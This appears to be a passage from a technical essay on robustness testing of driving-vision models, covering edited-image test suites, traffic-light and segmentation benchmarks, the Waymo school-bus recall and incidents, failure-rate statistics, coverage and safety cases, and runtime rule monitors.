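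Under SeFaR, the same model passed every S2 test when the background changed. This is consistent with RBT4DNN's result, because SeFaR's seeds were scenes in which the model already slowed down. If new backgrounds also shift the model's output towards braking, as the table of background results suggests, they were unlikely to cause S2 failures anyway.

Editing every generated scene, including those the model fails, and counting the changes in both directions would give a fairer picture of S2. Suppose the model fails to slow down in 800 of 1,000 scenes. If new backgrounds turned 150 of these failures into passes and none of the 200 passes into failures, SeFaR's count would be zero even though the background clearly affected the model.

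RBT4DNN looks for causes in another way, by comparing the failures of three ImageNet classifiers (VOLO-D5, CAformer-M36 and EfficientNet-B8). The networks produced 932 failures, and 36.3% of these were common to all three. When all three failed to name an insect, they most often answered "cardoon" or "daisy". One such picture showed a moth on a daisy, so "daisy" also describes something in it. The requirement is at least partly at fault, because it doesn't mention other objects.

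Failures unique to one network varied much more. One network often mistook insects for ticks, which have eight legs. When several good models fail on the same picture, a tester has reason to inspect the picture and the requirement first, but a failure by only one model more likely comes from the model itself.

### Colour, material and weather in segmentation

SeFaR's experiments cover one model per dataset, so they can't show whether sensitivity to an attribute is common across models. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 segmentation models in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*. They used a diffusion model to change the colour or material of an object, or the weather or artistic style of the whole image. These edits kept every outline in place, so the original pixel labels still applied.

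Their measure is intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels in both the model's region and the true region by the number in either. The score is the average over all classes, and a perfect model scores 100. The table gives the mean for all 13 models on two collections of edited photographs.

| Images | Pascal-EA | COCO-EA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.43 | 44.58 |
| Reconstructed with no change | 83.19 | 43.89 |
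| New colour | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| New material | 60.04 | 39.15 |
| New weather | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| New style | 76.15 | 35.59 |

The second row is the kind of control that SeFaR lacks. Passing a photograph through the diffusion model without changing anything lowered the score on Pascal-EA by 1.24 points. The full drop for colour was 3.96 points, so the process itself accounted for nearly a third of it. The process accounted for very little of the drop for material.

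Which attribute lowers scores most depends on the images. Yin and colleagues conclude that all the models are most vulnerable to changes in material. This is true on Pascal-EA, but on COCO-EA new weather and new style lowered the average more than new materials did. DeepLabV3, the design that SeFaR tested on Mars, scored 74.26 on the reconstructed Pascal photographs, 69.21 with new weather and 45.49 with new materials. Wooden or stone buses are much rarer than green cars, so the largest drop isn't necessarily the most urgent.

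These scores may understate the damage. To remove faulty edits, Yin and colleagues ran a separate segmentation model on each picture and excluded any pixel where that model's error was more than twice, or less than half, the usual error for the pixel's class. The filter therefore removes pixels that exceed the upper limit whether the edit went wrong or the new appearance is hard to recognise.

### Traffic lights

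S2 and S3 both depend on recognising a traffic light, and Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested that ability separately in *TigAug*. They altered photographs from two public collections in 12 ways and ran them through four detectors. Seven alterations imitated weather or camera faults, and the other five changed the lights themselves. With m for the detector and τ for the alteration, the expected results were

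$$m(\tau(x)) = m(x) \quad \text{for fog, blur and the like,}$$
$$m(\tau(x)) = \tau(m(x)) \quad \text{for changes to the lights.}$$

The second rule covers relevant attributes, such as the colour of a light.

The researchers scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds every light, names its state correctly and draws a tight box around it. Across all the alterations, the score fell by an average of 39.8% of its original value. People also judged whether the altered images from one collection looked natural.

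| Alteration | Average fall in score | Images judged unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller lights | 17.1% | under 10% |
| Fog | 50.3% | between 32% and 56% |
| Motion blur | 63.5% | under 10% |
| Lights rotated by 90° | 63.9% | between 32% and 56% |

Motion blur is the most convincing of these failures, because the score fell by almost two thirds and few of the images looked unnatural. The results for fog and rotation are harder to interpret, because the original detectors' scores fell less when the researchers excluded unnatural images.

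A loose bounding box lowers the score even when the colour is right, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more missed red lights. But the failures did include missed lights, lights with the wrong state, and car tail lights labelled as traffic lights.

The small drop for smaller lights is little reassurance about the distant lights that caused trouble in S2. In an image 1,280 pixels wide, the alteration shrinks each light to 80% of its size, as if it were 25% further away. A light 40 metres away would look as if it were 50 metres away, which is still much closer than 150 metres.

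Lu and colleagues then added some of the altered images to the training data. The detectors' scores on altered test images rose by an average of 67.5%, while their scores on ordinary images hardly changed. One detector, YOLOv5, trained on all 12 alterations together, scored 0.608 on altered images, nearly as high as the original version's 0.615 on unaltered ones. The test images had the same 12 kinds of alteration as the training images, so the gain may not extend to other kinds. Yin and colleagues found such a limit when they trained a segmentation model with AugMix, a standard mixture of random image distortions. The model's score on reconstructed photographs rose from 87.52 to 91.58, but its score on objects with new materials fell from 61.52 to 56.79.

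## What passed tests say about a vehicle on the road

SeFaR and RBT4DNN test a single model on single images. In a driverless car, the vision model is one part of a larger system. Other software predicts what each road user will do next and plans the car's path and speed, and a person in a remote office may answer questions when the software needs help. The vision model can pass every test and the car can still break the law because of a fault elsewhere in the system. The school bus incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis include faults of this kind.

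### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), by the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, the taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the students getting off, and past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

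School districts had been counting the times Waymo cars passed stopped school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six in Atlanta between May and 11 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the school district's lawyers to Waymo, reported 19 in Austin so far that school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one case, the car passed the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars while children travel to and from school. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would comply with the demand and whether it planned a recall.

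Waymo filed a recall of the software in 3,067 cars on 10 December 2025 and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to make room. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and the company corrected the software in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

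The recalled fault probably doesn't explain every incident. Atlanta's incidents began in May, three months before the release that introduced the fault. Five of Austin's 19 incidents came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may still have been waiting for the correction. More followed in Austin on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, when every car had the correction. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* put the city's total at 24. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported nine incidents in Atlanta by late January.

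The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, opened its own inquiry on 23 January 2026. It also looked into another Austin incident on 25 March, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Phil Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

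In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the agency wants to know whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction, so the correction didn't remove every cause. The higher count afterward doesn't mean that the correction made things worse, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months, while NHTSA may have had up to a year of later incidents to count.

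Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Blad reported that Waymo's chief safety officer had said in January that there had been no collisions and that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In Austin, the school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 were about 0.3% of the total. These totals don't show whether Waymo's cars or human drivers pass stopped buses more often, because they don't include how many stopped buses each group encountered.

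### What an image test could have caught

The recalled fault appeared after the car had responded to the bus. The error was in predicting what the bus would do and in choosing to make way for it, so a vision model that labelled every school bus and stop arm correctly would not have prevented the fault. To find it before release, a tester would have had to run the prediction and planning software in a simulator for as long as a bus takes to load, and check that the car stayed where it was.

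The car's viewpoint may partly explain the Atlanta incident of 22 September. Waymo said the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (2025). If so, a requirement that applies only when a stop sign is visible wouldn't have covered the scene. But the bus also had its crossing control arm out, a bar that swings from the front bumper to keep children where the driver can see them, and students were getting off on the side the car approached from. A tester could write a separate requirement for a bus seen from its right that applies when the arm or the students are visible, and then vary the weather and the buildings behind the bus.

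The best-documented incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a bus picking up students shortly before 8 a.m., in clear weather and on a dry road, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The taxi's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, the worker answered "No", and the taxi and the car behind it drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

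If a tester had taken a picture from the taxi when it stopped and required the car not to accelerate, the taxi would have passed. The wrong answer came from a person, and the software acted on it. An image test could still have been useful, because the question the software asked matches the requirement suggested earlier for a detector, to label the bus as a school bus with active signals. By changing the background and the neighbouring cars, a tester could measure how often the detector gets this wrong and how often it is so unsure that the software has to ask a person. The NTSB's preliminary report does not make clear whether the software was unsure or always asks before passing a bus.

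The same pictures could also test the remote workers. A tester could show them short clips of buses with and without active signals, at the size and quality they see at work, and count the wrong answers. A still picture taken while the lamps were dark would be particularly hard. So would a clip in which other cars drive past the bus, since a worker might conclude from this that there was no need to stop.

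Waymo's cars also have sensors other than cameras, which makes image test results harder to interpret. A laser scanner measures shape and distance, so it could detect an extended stop arm that sun glare hides from the camera. A car may therefore behave correctly even if its vision model fails image tests. A car whose model passes can still behave incorrectly if the software badly combines correct readings from the two sensors.

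In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect stopped school buses and what part remote workers play. It also asked for recordings that show each car's planned path alongside the movements the car predicted for other road users. These recordings could show whether the software missed a bus or recognised it and then passed it. Until investigators publish causes for the remaining incidents, there is no good reason to blame the vision model for them.

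### The statistics of a test with no failures

Suppose a model passes all n tests in a suite, and the tests are independent draws from some collection of pictures. If the model fails on a share p of that collection, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

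If a model passes all 1,000 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

SeFaR's 1,000 pictures for each attribute come from only 100 seeds, and edits of the same seed tend to pass or fail together. With m edits per seed and a correlation of ρ between their results, the pictures are worth roughly

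$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 pictures are worth about 182 tests, and the bound rises to 1.6%. If all ten edits of a seed always give the same result, only the 100 seeds count, and the bound is 3%. When every test passes, the results themselves give no way to estimate ρ. A cautious tester would therefore use 3% for a result such as SeFaR's finding that new backgrounds caused no failures of requirement S1. Making 1,000 seeds with one edit each would justify the lower figure at the same cost in edits.

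Tests with real vehicles have the same problem on a smaller scale. School Transportation News reported that Waymo tested two cars with seven school buses of different makes. The duty to stop doesn't depend on the make of the bus, so make is a sensible attribute to vary. But the test included only seven buses, however often the cars drove past each one. If each make always gives the same result, cars that passed the test with all seven could still fail on up to 35% of makes.

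The bound applies only to the collection of pictures the tester sampled from. For SeFaR, that collection consists of edited versions of scenes that the model already got right. Real traffic has a different mix of vehicles, light and weather, and it includes scenes that the model gets wrong without any edits.

Even an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate in real traffic would be weak for a large fleet. Waymo's safety chief said the company's vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If only 1,000 of those encounters involved a stopped bus, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean three violations a week, twice as many as Austin was counting when it asked Waymo to stop. A tester needs about 30,000 independent passes to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

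The same reasoning applies to Waymo's record since March 2026. If its cars met 1,000 stopped buses in each of 20 school weeks without a citation, the upper bound on the citation rate would be 0.015% per encounter. These encounters come from real roads, which is a great advantage over edited pictures. But a car can pass a stopped bus without being cited. The first known case of the recalled fault, in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove on, led to no citation. The software will also have changed during those months, so the encounters don't all test the same system.

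### Recording the conditions that a test covers

A bound for one mix of pictures is of little use for another mix unless the tester records the conditions of each test. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework for doing this for faults that affect a car's camera. The paper has no experiments.

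The method begins with a table of everything that can degrade the picture, such as a scratched lens, a badly mounted camera or low light. Experts divide each factor into a few states. A scratch, for example, may be absent, low (the model can tolerate it) or high (it impairs detection). The next step is to list every combination of states within a group of related factors and remove those that can't occur. The group for wear and use has six factors with two or three states each, and 108 of its 144 combinations remain. Each remaining combination is a "situation", and situation coverage is the share of situations that the tests have included.

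Shahbeigi and colleagues then link the situations to a requirement. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position, under all the conditions in a named row of the table. The first row describes a camera with no faults, and later rows add faults one at a time and in combination. The researchers argue that performance and robustness belong in one statement, because a required level of performance means little without the conditions under which it must hold.

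The same method would work for scene attributes. An invented example for the school bus requirement shows why coverage matters to the statistics. A tester runs 1,000 independent tests, and the model passes them all:

| Condition | Share of real encounters | Tests passed | Upper bound on failure rate | Contribution to the overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 800 | 0.37% | 0.30% |
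| Rain | 15% | 200 | 1.5% | 0.22% |
| Low sun | 5% | 0 | 100% | 5% |

The last column multiplies the bound by the share of encounters. The total is about 5.5%, nearly all of it from the untested condition. If the tester moves 200 of the tests from clear daylight to low sun and the model still passes, the total falls to 0.7%. The three 95% bounds all hold at once with at least 85% confidence. To calculate the total, the tester needs data from the road on how common each condition is.

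High coverage can also be misleading, because one passed test is enough to mark a situation as covered, even though the upper bound on the failure rate there is still 95%. The five groups in the camera table have 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 situations, or 252 in total, but a real camera can have faults from several groups at once. Combining all five groups gives about 80 million situations. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most critical ones to future work.

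### How the results enter a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use under particular conditions. Shahbeigi and colleagues connect their requirements to AMLAS, a six-stage guide to building safety cases for machine-learning components. Its second stage sets requirements for performance and robustness, and later evidence has to show that the component meets them.

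For school buses, the main claim might be that the car does not pass a stopped bus when the law forbids it. This depends on several narrower claims:

- The vision model reports the bus and its signals.
- The prediction software does not treat a loading bus as one that is waiting to move off.
- The planning software keeps the car at rest until the duty ends.
- A mistaken remote worker cannot release the car.

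A run of SeFaR is evidence for the first claim only. To judge how strong that evidence is, a reviewer needs the exact requirement, the conditions covered, the number of independent seeds, the precondition match rate and the software version. The reviewer also needs a separate test of all the generated scenes, not just the seeds.

The software version matters because changing one component can undermine a claim about another. Waymo's features for making way had been in the cars before August 2025 without causing this problem, but new prediction software made them dangerous. A safety case written for the earlier release could have been sound and still not have applied to the cars on the road in September. Retesting the vision model after the update wouldn't have revealed this, because a detector that recognises buses correctly would still have passed.

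### Monitors that check rules while the car drives

A runtime monitor, like the one that Toledo and colleagues built, checks rules while the car is driving instead of before release. Several times a second, it builds a new scene graph and checks the rules, including rules that apply over a period of time, such as the requirement to stay stopped.

Such a monitor needs very little memory. As in the earlier formula for this duty, b means that a bus is ahead to which the duty applies and e that the car is at rest. With r for the end of the duty and t for the time, the monitor stores one value, h, which is true while the car must wait:

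$$h_t = \big(h_{t-1} \lor (b_t \land e_t)\big) \land \lnot r_t, \qquad \text{with an alarm if } h_t \land \lnot e_t.$$

The symbols ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". On 12 January, h would have become true when the taxi stopped for the bus. The passing cars and the remote worker's answer don't appear in the rule, so they would have changed nothing. As soon as the taxi moved, e would have become false with the stop arms still out, and the monitor would have raised an alarm. M4PC, the tool that alters a car's commands when they break a rule, could have used a rule like this one to keep the taxi at rest.

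However, a car that ignores the remote worker could get stuck. If the software mistook the reflectors on a parked bus for flashing lights, the rule would hold the car there for as long as the mistake lasted, unless a remote worker could release it. But if any "No" can release the car, the incident of 12 January can happen again. One compromise would be to accept a "No" only when the scene graph has no extended stop arm, and otherwise to ask a second person.

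The rule also has a gap because it applies only once the car has stopped. It would have missed the case in which a car slowed to 5 mph and drove on. To cover that case, the monitor needs a second rule that a moving car must slow down for the bus, and it has to apply that rule early. A car travelling at 30 mph needs about 36 metres for a firm but ordinary stop, so an alarm that sounds as the car passes the stop arm is too late to prevent the violation.

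A monitor that relies on the car's own perception misses whatever that perception misses. If the Atlanta taxi couldn't detect the lights or the stop sign, b would have been false and the monitor would have raised no alarm. Tests before release are better at finding such weaknesses, because the tester knows that the bus is there.

Monitors can count how often a rule applies on real roads and how often the car breaks it, which tests on edited pictures can't do. NHTSA asked Waymo for one such count, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. An analysis of rising rates in Waymo's own field data had already led its engineers to the fault behind its recall. Testers can also use scenes from the monitors' logs as new seeds, and the logs show which conditions are common enough to deserve more tests.

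The log leaves out any bus that the software never recognises, counting neither the encounter nor any violation. A car that often fails to recognise buses could therefore have no violations on record. Austin's count doesn't have this problem, because the district recorded the violations with cameras mounted on its buses.
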